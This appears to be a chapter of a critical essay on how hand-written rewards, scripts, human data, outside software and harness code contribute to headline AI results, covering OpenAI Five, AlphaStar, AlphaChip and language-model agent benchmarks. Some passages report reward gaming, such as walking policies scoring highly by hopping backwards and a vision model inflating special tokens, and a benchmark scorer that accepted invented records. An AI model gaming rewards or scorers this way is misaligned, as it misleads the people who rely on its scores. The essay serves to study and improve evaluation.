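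OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game. It could play with or against only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the team removed some items that let a player control several units at once. In early training, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%, and Berner and colleagues suggest that the full system might have learned a larger pool with a similar delay. OpenAI's post on the victory (2019) gives a reason to doubt this. The team had spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, and the system's play with the new ones reached about the 95th percentile of players but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time.

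Berner and colleagues explain the scripts mainly by the project's history. They gave the policy control of a few actions at first and more over time. Each addition took engineering work and could destabilise training, because the policy might quickly learn never to use a new action before finding out when it helped. When they first let the policy decide whether to pay for a dead hero's immediate return, it chose less well than the script had. Once the system was superhuman, they saw no reason to replace the remaining scripts, though they believed that a policy with full control could become stronger.

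That belief is plausible, but the team did not test it. If it is right, the scripts held OpenAI Five back and the victory is no less impressive. But carefully chosen builds may have removed the need for a long and difficult search. In either case, the policy did not make those decisions, so a claim that it learned the whole game fails the ownership condition.

### Training on wins and losses alone

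The team ran one small experiment without any intermediate rewards, and the agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On this scale, random play scored 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points meant winning roughly 80% of games. A bot that the team had coded by hand, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, scored about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions scored 254.

This is good evidence that self-play can produce competent Dota play without a shaped reward. The result surprised Berner and colleagues, who elsewhere in the paper call the additional signals important for successful training. Both statements can be true, because the run without shaping learned much more slowly than the one with it. OpenAI reported a similar result from an earlier test in one-against-one games, where a program rewarded only for winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly and reached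 70 points, compared with 90 for its best program.

The experiment does not show that OpenAI Five could have beaten the champions without shaping. The gap between 155 and 254 equals about twelve steps in skill, where a player at each step beats a player one step below in 80% of games. A longer run might have closed the gap or might have levelled off, as the one-against-one program partly did. The comparison was also imperfect, because the team removed shaping and lengthened the horizon from three minutes to an hour in the same run. The longer horizon was sensible, since a distant win would otherwise have had almost no weight in training.

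The experiment also did not test the scripts. Berner and colleagues list no changes apart from the reward and the horizon, so fixed rules presumably still chose the items and abilities in this run. The experiment removed only part of the human knowledge in OpenAI Five, so it does not prove that the system needed none.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and where

| Component | June 2018 post | April 2019 post | Paper's abstract | Rest of the paper |
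|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | Yes | No | No | Yes, with every amount |
| Item and ability builds | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Item swaps | No | No | No | Yes |
| Courier script | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Action filters | No | No | No | Yes |
| Processed inputs | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Limited choice of heroes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lane penalty | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The abstract of *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning* (2019) concludes that OpenAI Five's victory "demonstrates that self-play reinforcement learning can achieve superhuman performance on a difficult task". OpenAI's web page for the paper carries only this abstract. The main text mentions the scripts and the additional rewards within its first few pages, and the appendices give enough detail to reconstruct most of the design. Few papers on a result this prominent make it so easy to tell which parts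 were learned and which were engineered by hand.

The posts vary more in what they disclose. The June 2018 post said that the system learns "entirely from self-play" and uses "no human data", but further down it disclosed the shaped reward, the hard-coded builds and the imported courier script. Two months later, after OpenAI Five had lost two games to professionals, OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) said that the system "teaches itself Dota from scratch". It also said that the courier was scripted and listed removing "the last pieces of scripted logic" as one of the next steps. The April 2019 victory post attributed the improvement since those losses to eight times more training compute, and mentioned neither the scripts nor the shaped reward.

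OpenAI could fairly reply that "self-play" describes where the training games came from. But a newcomer would probably take it to mean more than that, and "from scratch" is difficult to defend for a system that used item builds written in advance. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, a report on the June 2018 post, repeated that the bots did not rely on human gameplay. It covered the limited heroes and the processed inputs but left out the builds and the courier script, although the post had disclosed both.

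As with the robot hand, the paper discloses much more than the announcement does. One more sentence in the victory post would have been enough disclosure: "OpenAI Five learned to move, fight and coordinate by playing itself, using a reward we designed, while fixed scripts chose its items and abilities and ran its courier, in a version of the game with 17 heroes." OpenAI Five would still have been the first AI system to beat the world champions at an esports game.

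### Questions for any reinforcement-learning result

1. Which events earned a reward, how much did each pay, and which of them was the actual goal?
2. Did the extra rewards have the potential-based form? If not, did anyone check that a higher reward went with more success at the task?
3. Who wrote the reward, and how many versions did they try?
4. Did any entry pay directly for a behaviour that the announcement presents as a discovery?
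5. Did the designers remove only impossible actions, or legal ones too?
6. Which decisions did scripts make during the test, including any before the task began?
7. What did the policy observe, and how much had other code already interpreted?
8. Which parts of the usual task did the test leave out?
9. Did anyone train the system without the extra rewards? At what scale, and what else changed?

### Hand-designed rewards in 2026

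Robotics papers now often answer the first question with a table. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) says it uses "minimal reward engineering" and lists each task's reward beside the test for success. For picking up a bottle, the robot earns 10 for lifting it to the target height, which is also the test for success. Small penalties for fast or jerky movement apply to every task. The table also shows an exception. When placing a plate in a dish rack, the robot earns a separate reward for returning to the starting position afterwards, a minor addition that qualifies the claim that the tasks needed no shaping.

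*AnyBody* (2026), on controlling humanoid robots, relies on much more hand-engineering and reports it in an appendix. The reward weight on precise positioning is 3 for walking and 12 for writing and reaching, and reaching has its own penalty for entering an obstacle. These details let readers see that people tuned the reward for each family of tasks.

Some researchers now have language models write the reward code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods, which repeatedly propose a reward, train a policy with it and revise the reward. The question about the number of versions matters more here, because a program may try dozens before anyone reports a result. The study also found that a high reward can be poor evidence of a skill. On simulated walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 learned policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the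 two authors who watched the recordings judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written scripts scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

Rewards for language models raise the same issues. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) publishes the formula it used to train a model to reason in Cantonese:

$$R = m_{\text{lang}}\, g_{\text{fmt}}\,(0.5\, r_t + 0.5\, \bar r_a)$$

Here $r_t$ is the score for the task itself, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and $\bar r_a$ is the average of three measures of style: signs of step-by-step reasoning, the length of the response and the length of the reasoning. The other two factors lower the score if the response uses the wrong language and set it to zero if the format is faulty. A wrong answer with full marks for style therefore earns 0.5, as much as a correct answer with none. If the trained model writes out its reasoning at greater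 length, this is at least partly because its designers rewarded it for doing so.

*ATLAS* (2026), on a model that reasons about images, goes further and measures the effect of its hand-set penalties. The model earns a reward for using special tokens that trigger visual operations, and loses some of it for using too many. Without that penalty, it collected the reward by producing up to 18.7 of these tokens per answer, and its score on BLINK, a visual perception test, fell from 51.3 to 47.0. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, gives its extra reward the potential-based form but warns that its training method only approximates the theorem's conditions. It therefore presents the theorem as an argument for the design, not as a guarantee.

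Publishing the formula does not correct a misleading title. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that the model judges its own answers. But the reward is a fixed formula that gives up to 1 point for length, up to 1 for the proportion of distinct words, and 0.3 for punctuation, and subtracts 0.3 from answers of fewer than five words. Fifty different words and a full stop would score the maximum of about 2.3, regardless of their medical content. The paper gives the maximum as about 1.3, and readers can catch this inconsistency only because the paper includes the formula.

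## Checking for human examples and outside software: AlphaStar and chip placement

People and outside programs can also contribute through a system's inputs, which a check of its rewards, actions and scripts won't cover. Experts may have recorded themselves doing the task for the system to imitate, or another program may have done part of the work before the learner received the data. Google teams used human examples in AlphaStar and an outside program in a method for laying out computer chips. The AlphaStar team mentioned the human examples in its paper's abstract and measured how much they helped. The chip team's paper did not mention the commercial program its method relied on, and outsiders learned of it from the code a year later.

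### How AlphaStar used human games

AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. In the technical paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate that AlphaStar has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. They thought it very unlikely that trial and error alone would find good strategies. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will play worse at first if it builds aircraft that it can't yet use, so training discourages it from ever learning to use them.

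DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, therefore started by training a neural network to imitate people. The network learned to predict each player's next action in 971,000 recorded games, or replays, by players in the top 22%. DeepMind then refined the network on 16,000 games won by much stronger players.

Next came reinforcement learning, in a league where versions of AlphaStar played one another. An agent earned 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no discount for delay. Human games still influenced this stage in three ways:

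- Every agent started as a copy of the imitation network.
- An agent paid a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. The penalty used the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
- The main agents sometimes earned extra rewards, or pseudo-rewards, for following the strategy of a particular human game.

For the pseudo-rewards, the team summarised each replay in a statistic $z$, which contains the player's build order (the first 20 units and buildings, in sequence) and a record of which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, z)$ is the probability of each action $a_t$ given the agent's observations so far, $s_t$, and the chosen $z$.

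During training, the team drew a $z$ at random from the human games and gave the agent pseudo-rewards for staying close to it. For build orders, the team measured closeness by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. If the human built a worker, a supply depot and a barracks, and the agent skipped the depot, the distance would be 1. For the rest of $z$, the team used the Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ between two lists. Each kind of pseudo-reward was active 25% of the time.

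Behaviour that a network copies from replays is learned, because the network acquires it from data, even though people worked out the strategies. The statistic $z$ is hand-engineered, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing its contents "required domain knowledge". The pseudo-rewards are a form of reward shaping that favours human openings.

For the games that produced AlphaStar's official rating, the team used a version of the policy that received no $z$. The learned policy therefore made its own strategic decisions, including what to build, which OpenAI Five had left to fixed scripts. It would still be wrong to announce that AlphaStar had discovered StarCraft strategy by itself.

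### What the human games contributed

DeepMind tested AlphaStar anonymously against people on the game's official online ladder. The imitation network, with no reinforcement learning, reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning raised the final agents' ratings to between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races they played. That put them above 99.8% of players and in Grandmaster, the top league.

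Reinforcement learning did badly without the human games, however. Vinyals and colleagues ran an ablation on one map and one pairing of races, with shorter training, and rated the results on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0:

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from the imitation network | 1,400 |
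| The same, with $z$ and its pseudo-rewards as well | 1,540 |

The agent without human data scored below the game's weakest built-in opponent, the "very easy" bot, which scored 418 on this scale. The penalty added 380 points, while reinforcement learning without it added 84. A team that disclosed only that it "initialised" its system from human data would leave out the larger part of the human contribution.

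The ablation leaves open whether an agent could play well without human games, since a longer run might have got further. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without imitating people, but its designers put their knowledge of the game into a detailed reward, whereas DeepMind used recordings of players.

### Limits on speed and sight

A program can also beat people by clicking faster or seeing more of the map. For the ladder games, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it move a camera around the map, as human players do. These limits are hand-engineered, but they strengthen the claim because they remove advantages unrelated to strategy.

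Some differences remained. AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map, and it received details that people have to infer or remember, such as how soon an enemy unit could attack again. Dario Wünsch, a professional player known as TLO, judged the conditions "very fair", but he belonged to the team and co-authored the paper.

The first announcement, in January 2019, concerned a less restricted system. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that the program had beaten Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. The post attributed the best earlier results partly to "hand-crafting major elements of the system" and partly to simplified rules or superhuman abilities. By contrast, it described AlphaStar as a neural network "trained directly from raw game data by supervised learning and reinforcement learning".

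The contrast is fair as far as scripts are concerned. The post also explained that the network started by imitating human games, so anyone who read past the introduction would know that AlphaStar had not learned from nothing. The claim that the matches took place "without any game restrictions" is harder to defend, because DeepMind disclosed further down that the agents played only one race, against the same race, on one map.

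The agents in those matches also had no camera and could observe every visible unit on the map at once. DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won by making better decisions, noting that it averaged about 280 actions a minute, against 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch. Five days after publication, DeepMind clarified that Wünsch's figure was high because of rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. The original post also reported that, in an exhibition match after the main series, Komincz beat a prototype that had to use a camera. One game against a version with only seven days of training is weak evidence, but it was the only public test of DeepMind's argument at the time. The stricter limits in the later paper largely answered the objection.

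A headline claim for the ladder result could read, "AlphaStar learned StarCraft II by imitating 971,000 human games and then playing against itself with rewards for following human openings, and it reached the top league under limits on its speed and view."

### Placing blocks on a chip

A modern chip contains a huge number of tiny logic circuits, called standard cells, and often hundreds of larger blocks, called macros, most of which store data. A file called the netlist specifies which parts must be connected. Macro placement means deciding where the large blocks go. A poor arrangement lengthens the wires, which can slow the chip and increase its power use.

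In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a reinforcement-learning method for this task in the journal Nature. They wrote that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The method, which Google later named AlphaChip, works as follows, according to Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a study by a group at the University of California, San Diego:

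1. Fixed code divides the chip's surface into a grid and gathers the standard cells into clusters.
2. The learned policy places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell.
3. A conventional algorithm positions the clusters around the macros. It pulls connected parts together and pushes overlapping ones apart.
4. A formula scores the layout, and the policy receives the negative of the score as its reward.

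The score, which the San Diego group calls the proxy cost, is

$$R = \text{Wirelength} + \gamma\,\text{Density} + \lambda\,\text{Congestion}$$

The wirelength term is an estimate, because nobody has routed any wires yet. For each set of points that must be connected, the estimate is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains them, $(\max x_i - \min x_i) + (\max y_i - \min y_i)$. Density measures how full the most crowded grid cells are, and congestion measures how heavily wires would use the busiest ones. The designers choose the weights $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. Once the macros are in place, commercial software positions the standard cells and routes the wires.

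The learned policy therefore decides only where each macro goes, and other software does the rest. This is acceptable because the headline claim was about a method for laying out chips, and the Nature paper described most of the steps.

### The program that the paper did not mention

The omission concerned the first step, forming the clusters. Google's code did this using a position for every component on the chip, including the macros, and these positions came from a commercial design program. That program had therefore produced a rough layout of the whole chip before the learned policy placed anything.

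TILOS's *Our Progress*, a log that the San Diego group kept with its public code, records how the group found this out. Google released part of its code in January 2022 and added the script that forms the clusters on 10 June. The group saw that the script's input file contained x and y coordinates for each component. It called this "very unexpected", because the Nature paper did not mention it, and asked about it on the project's public issue page. A month later, Google added a note to the code confirming that the input had "all of its nodes already placed".

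Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, later explained the step in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They wrote that the rough layout came from physical synthesis, the preceding stage of ordinary chip design, and that the code used it only to even out the sizes of the clusters. They also wrote that the policy never received the coordinates and did not place standard cells. If so, the policy still chose the macro locations itself, and the ownership condition holds for that decision. But anyone who followed the original description would have built a different system, and nobody could tell from that description whether the difference mattered.

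### Three attempts to measure its effect

The San Diego group tested this by giving the clustering script meaningless coordinates. Its test case was Ariane, an open-source processor design with 133 macros, in an old 45-nanometre technology. With real coordinates, the finished chip needed 4.30 metres of wire. The group then ran three tests with all the components stacked at a single point, first near the middle, then at the lower-left corner, then at the upper-right corner, and retrained the policy each time. The wire was 10.3%, 7.2% and 8.2% longer, respectively. Cheng and colleagues describe these percentages as reductions due to the real coordinates, but the logged lengths show that they are increases over the run with real coordinates.

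This evidence is weaker than it looks because the group compared all three results with the same single run, so a lucky result there would have made all three look bad. Across 18 other training runs on Ariane, wire length had a standard deviation of about 5%. TILOS reported that power consumption hardly changed, at 301.7 milliwatts with real coordinates and between 300.8 and 302.4 milliwatts without them.

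Goldie and colleagues also objected to the test's design. They argued that stacking every component at one point gave the balancing step meaningless input, so the poor clusters were unsurprising. In their own ablation, they skipped the step and changed a setting in the clustering program to keep the clusters even. On one block of a Google AI chip, the wire length fell from 5,176 with the rough layout to 5,133 without it, while the timing measures got slightly worse. They concluded that the step was unnecessary and said Google had already dropped it from production.

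That ablation also has weaknesses. In a comment under *Updates Spark Uproar*, a 2024 Communications of the ACM news report on the dispute, a reader pointed out that Google had chosen a single new test block, with far less wire than the blocks in the original paper and a density of only about 24%. Even a careless layout might do well on such a sparse block.

The San Diego group repeated its experiment in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. It used a 7-nanometre version of Ariane, newer Google code and twice as much training. It also added a test with no coordinates, which answers the objection about stacking.

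| Test | Design | What replaced the rough layout | Change in wire length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 2023 | Ariane, 45 nm | All components at one point (three versions) | 7.2% to 10.3% longer |
| Goldie and colleagues, 2024 | One Google chip block | Nothing, with a different clustering setting | 0.8% shorter |
| Updated assessment, 2025 | Ariane, 7 nm | All components at one point (three versions), or nothing | 3.2% to 7.2% shorter |

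The San Diego group had good reason to confirm its earlier finding, but it reported that the benefit had disappeared. Although the Nature paper did not mention a commercial program, the evidence that this program improved Google's results is now weak.

Google may also have disclosed the program outside the paper. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues wrote that the need for coordinates had not been apparent during the paper's review, but their updated assessment describes the use of the synthesis program and its coordinates as "well-discussed" in both the peer-review file, which Nature published after the paper, and a later addendum. An outsider would have had to read that file as well as the paper before accusing Google of complete nondisclosure.

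### The wider dispute

By then the argument had shifted to whether the method worked as well as Google claimed. In 2022, Google declined to approve publication of *Stronger Baselines*, a critical paper by Google researchers. It also fired a researcher who had questioned the work, and he sued for wrongful termination, alleging fraud. Goldie and colleagues quote a sworn declaration that he had told a Google investigator he suspected fraud but had no evidence.

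The San Diego study, which followed in early 2023, found that human experts produced better final layouts than Google's method on the larger designs. It also tested simulated annealing, a 1980s technique that makes many small random changes to a layout and keeps mostly the good ones. The resulting layouts needed less wire than those from Google's method in five of six cases.

On 20 September 2023 Nature attached an editor's note to Google's paper, warning that its "performance claims" had "been called into question". A favourable commentary from the same issue as the paper was retracted by its author. A year later Nature removed the note and published an addendum by Google's team, which included the ablation on the single block. Goldie and colleagues say a Nature editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". Around the same time, Google released a checkpoint containing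 the network's weights after training on 20 of Google's own chip blocks.

Igor Markov, a chip design specialist, was not satisfied. He had circulated a critique in June 2023, and he published the final version in November 2024 as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024). In it, he combines the findings of *Stronger Baselines* and the San Diego study, and accuses Google's team of withholding "a critical detail" about the coordinates. He overstates the coordinates' effect when he writes that they improved "key metrics" by 7–10%, because the San Diego study reported this only for wire length on one design. His complaint that outsiders could not reproduce the results from the published description is much better supported.

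Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean wrote *That Chip Has Sailed* in reply. Their main point was that the San Diego group had not run their method:

- The group trained the policy from scratch on each design, whereas Google had first trained it on 20 other blocks for 48 hours.
- It used 26 programs to collect experience, against Google's 512, and 8 graphics processors against 16.
- It stopped some training runs before performance had levelled off.
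- It tested 45- and 12-nanometre designs, while Google's were below 7.

In response to the first point, the San Diego group pointed out that Google's own guide to the code described the results of training from scratch as "comparable or better" than the paper's, and that Google had not yet released a checkpoint. Goldie and colleagues reply that the code always allowed users to do the preliminary training themselves.

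All the main participants had something at stake. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own paper and a method that Google uses in its chips. Kahng and Cheng had helped write RePlAce, an academic program that the Nature paper claimed to beat. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov's article did not disclose that he held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, or that he had co-written *Stronger Baselines*. These interests don't settle who was right, but they make results that outsiders can rerun more valuable than any participant's assurances.

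### What the released checkpoint showed

The San Diego group designed its updated assessment to meet Google's objections. The group started from Google's checkpoint, raised the number of experience collectors to 256, doubled the training time and added 7-nanometre designs. It kept 8 graphics processors, citing a paper in which Google researchers recommended this setup.

Google was right that preliminary training matters. On one large design, BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, starting from the checkpoint instead of training from scratch reduced the wire needed from 47.8 metres to 33.2. On another, training succeeded only when it started from the checkpoint.

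Even with the checkpoint, the method was not the best available. Human experts needed 25.9 metres of wire for BlackParrot, and a commercial program from Cadence needed 23.1. Simulated annealing had the best proxy cost in six of nine test cases and the checkpoint in two, although the checkpoint beat annealing on one timing measure in six of the nine. Human layouts were better overall in five of the six cases with larger designs. The checkpoint also used about 24 times as much computation as annealing on BlackParrot.

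These results count heavily against the claim that the method beats older ones in general. They are weaker evidence about how it performs on Google's own chips, which outsiders cannot test. Goldie and colleagues report that in a blind internal comparison on 20 blocks in 2020, their method beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. They also report that Google used 10, 15 and then 25 of its layouts in three successive generations of AI chips. Google is unlikely to have put layouts it knew were bad into such expensive products. But Markov suggests that a company may use its own tools on parts of a chip that don't limit its speed, and adoption alone doesn't prove that annealing would have done worse. Communications of the ACM asked Google for results on public test designs but did not get them.

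### Where to look for an outside tool

The San Diego group opened an input file and found that the commercial program had been used. Coordinates in a placement program's input are an obvious warning sign, because the program is supposed to produce them. A reviewer can check other programs' inputs for similar signs, for example a draft solution given to a program that writes proofs, or labelled objects given to one that is supposed to recognise them.

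| Where to look | What turned up in these cases |
|---|---|
| Fields in the input file | Coordinates for every component before placement began |
| Scripts that prepare the input | A clustering step that read those coordinates |
| Inputs to the policy, and terms in the training objective | AlphaStar's $z$, and its penalty for departing from human play |
| Starting weights | AlphaStar's imitation network; AlphaChip's practice on 20 blocks |
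| Default settings | Different weights in the proxy cost from those in the Nature paper |
| Parts released only as compiled programs | AlphaChip's scoring formula and the algorithm that positions clusters |
| Training logs | San Diego runs that stopped after 160,000 to 350,000 steps |
| Issue pages, notes added to the code, and peer-review files | The San Diego group's question about the coordinates, Google's confirmation of them, and discussion of their source |

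The San Diego group published its training logs, and Goldie and colleagues used them as evidence against the group's criticism. Without the logs, they could not have argued that some of the group's runs had ended too early.

The main code may not be enough. Google's first release did not include the clustering script, so somebody who had searched it carefully in the spring of 2022 could still have missed the commercial program. A reviewer should ask for:

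1. One complete input file, exactly as the first program in the process receives it, with an explanation of each field.
2. Every script that runs before and after the learned component, and the name and version of any outside software.
3. The source of the starting weights, and a list of the data behind them. Google released AlphaChip's checkpoint without its training data, so, as Markov notes, outsiders cannot rule out that a test design was in it.
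4. A run without the suspect input, repeated several times. The developers should explain how they removed it, since a meaningless replacement can do damage of its own.
5. The outside program's own result on the same task.

In the San Diego group's first study, the rough layout came from Cadence's program, which had already placed the macros. Ariane needed 4.06 metres of wire with that placement and 4.89 metres after Google's method replaced it. The learned policy was evidently not copying Cadence's placement, and on this measure it made the layout worse.

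Developers may reply that they are not allowed to publish such a comparison. Goldie and colleagues say standard licences for commercial chip-design software forbid it. But vendors sometimes give permission. Cadence let the San Diego group publish its results and the scripts that ran the software, so that anyone with a licence could repeat the tests.

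## Prompts, tools and control code around language models

The harness around a language model runs throughout the task, so at many points its fixed code can make a decision that readers credit to the model. In the chip-placement dispute, by contrast, the outside program finished before the learned policy placed its first block.

### What a harness does during a task

Suppose a company announces that its model can fix bugs in software. A single run might go like this:

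1. The harness sends a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's request. If it tells the model to reproduce the bug, look at the latest changes and write a test, an engineer has supplied the plan.
2. It adds a list of tools and runs the ones the model asks for. A tool that returns the ten most suspicious lines of code has done much of the searching.
3. It manages memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness may summarise old messages or keep a list of files already checked. Without that list, the model might go round in circles.
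4. It retries. If a tool fails or the model's reply is garbled, fixed code may repeat the step, and the model never has to deal with the failure.
5. It applies a stopping rule. If fixed code ends the run as soon as the tests pass, the model doesn't have to judge whether the bug is fixed.
6. It may start the whole task again, sometimes thousands of times.
7. It selects one of the attempts to submit, for example by running tests on all of them.

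Running a model several times and selecting one of its answers can greatly change its score. If a model fixes a certain bug in 10% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$. The system would therefore succeed about 88% of the time if its harness always selected a correct fix when there was one, but only 10% of the time if the harness selected an attempt at random.

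Engineers can instead leave most of these decisions to the model, which can keep its own notes, choose whether to repeat a failed call, and run the tests before it reports that the bug is fixed. "The agent retries failed calls" is therefore poor disclosure, because readers can't tell whether the model or fixed code decides to retry.

### A benchmark on which a script matched the leading models

Under Zhang and colleagues' ownership condition, the model must make the decisions a claim is about. They applied this condition to ComtradeBench, a benchmark that some of them had built earlier. In it, an agent has to collect trade records from a simulated online service, which delivers them a page at a time and sometimes returns errors, repeats records or mixes in rows of totals. The agent must fetch every page, retry after errors, remove the duplicates and totals, and submit the rest with a log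 of its work. A seed number determines the faults, so every model can face the same ones.

The original harness retried failed requests, paged through the results, cleaned the records and submitted them. The model only supplied a few values, such as which query to run. On the published leaderboard, two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

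The scoring program was also flawed. It gave points for format, a tidy log and reporting the right number of rows, but never compared the records with the true ones. When the team submitted 2,345 invented records in the correct format, the submission scored 0.987 out of 1, the same score as the 2,345 real records. An empty file with good documentation scored 0.648.

The team made two repairs. They wrote a harness that left all of these decisions to the model, and they graded submissions against the true records with a measure called $F_1$. If $P$ is the share of submitted rows that are correct and $R$ is the share of true records that the agent submitted, then

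$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent that submits only real records but misses a third of them has $P = 1$ and $R = 2/3$, so it scores 0.8. GPT-5 typically did this on a task where the page contents kept changing.

With both repairs in place, eight models' scores covered almost the whole scale. Over five tasks with ten seeds each, the averages were 0.974 for Claude Fable 5, 0.943 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.930 for GPT-5, 0.924 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.805 for GPT-4o and 0.610 for GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0 on every run.

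To see whether one repair would have been enough, Zhang and colleagues ran a 2×2 experiment, which combines each harness with each scorer. Seven of the models did the duplicate-records task under both harnesses, with five seeds each, and both scorers graded every submission:

| Harness | Model | Score against the true records | Score from the original scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Each of the seven | 1.000 | 0.987 |
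| Model decides | Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Model decides | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Model decides | GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Model decides | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| Model decides | GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| Model decides | GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Model decides | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

Repairing only the scorer leaves all seven models tied at 1.000, because their submissions under the original harness were byte-identical. Repairing only the harness separates the models, but the scores are inaccurate. The old scorer puts GPT-5 well below Sonnet 4.6, although both submitted perfect records, and gives Llama more than half marks, although it got nothing right.

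The zeros are hard to interpret because the new harness required the model to copy every cleaned record into one long submission, which the old harness had done for it. In another experiment, where fixed code did the copying, Llama collected about 83% of the records. Its zero therefore reflects the copying at least as much as its decisions. The team dropped a task with 750 records because no model had enough output space to list them.

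GPT-4o's score of 0.400 is misleading in a similar way. In a longer test of 30 runs, it always started by requesting page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. It succeeded in the 14 runs where it then tried another page number and failed in the 16 where it kept repeating that request. Whenever it obtained the records, it removed the duplicates perfectly. Removing decisions from a harness can add new difficulties to a test, so a score is hard to interpret unless the report names the harness used.

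ComtradeBench is a small, artificial benchmark, and the 2×2 experiment used only one of its tasks. Zhang and colleagues also looked at τ-bench, a test by other researchers in which an agent serves a simulated customer. Its scorer passed their check, as the score fell from 1 to 0 when they corrupted one database entry in a successful run. But τ-bench comes with four harnesses, and the choice of harness affected the scores. Three models did the same 15 retail tasks with each harness. GPT-4o averaged 0.667 with two of them and 0.400 with another, called ReAct, a difference of four tasks. It tied for first under one harness and came last under ReAct.

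This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Each model tried each task once, and none of the differences between harnesses was statistically significant. When the team repeated one set of 15 tasks without changing anything, Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, half as much as the largest difference between harnesses. All three models did worst with ReAct, which is stronger evidence that the harness mattered than any single difference.

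### Gemini and Claude play Pokémon

On 2 May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a video game from the 1990s in which the player explores a world and trains creatures to fight. "Gemini 2.5 Pro just completed Pokémon Blue!", wrote Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a post quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue*. Joel Z, a software engineer with no connection to Google, had built the harness and streamed the game live. He described the harness on his project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), and Google gave a fuller account in its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Together they allow an ownership map:

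| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Working out what is on the screen | Mostly fixed code, which reads the game's memory and describes it in text |
| Remembering which places the player has explored | Fixed code, which keeps a labelled map |
| Setting goals, fighting battles and choosing destinations | Gemini |
| Finding a route through a maze | Gemini, or a second copy of it with a special prompt |
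| Solving boulder puzzles | Gemini at first, later another copy with a special prompt |
| Criticising recent play, every 25 turns | Another copy of Gemini |
| Changing the harness during the game | Joel Z, in the first run |

Gemini struggled to read the Game Boy's screen and depended on the text descriptions. It played about as well when the developer removed the images for part of the game. A claim that Gemini can play Pokémon by looking at the screen would therefore fail the ownership condition. A claim that it can plan is much stronger. After losing to one opponent, for example, Gemini spent more than 24 hours of play strengthening two of its creatures for a rematch. Gemini also found its own routes, since the special copy had to work out each path by reasoning, though it relied on a map drawn by fixed code.

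The first run took 813 hours, and Joel Z improved the harness as problems came up. He added the copy for boulder puzzles after Gemini had solved two of four in one dungeon and then slowed down. By his account, he gave only one specific hint, that Gemini had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. The essay *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* also mentions that he told a confused Gemini to stay on one floor and solve its maze, but Gemini left the floor anyway.

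A second run, with the harness fixed, took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first. It used a newer version of Gemini, the finished tools and a prompt instructing the model to play like a newcomer, so the time saved can't be attributed to the harness or the model alone.

Comparisons with Claude had the same flaw. Anthropic had promoted Pokémon as a test of Claude, and one of its employees ran a similar stream. In April 2025 Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, posted that Gemini had earned five of the game's badges while the next best model had three, "though with a different agent harness". According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude with about a third as many actions. But Gemini received detailed text labels and a map, while Claude had neither and instead had a tool that walked its character to any reachable point on the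 screen. The essay concluded that no one could tell from the two runs which model was better.

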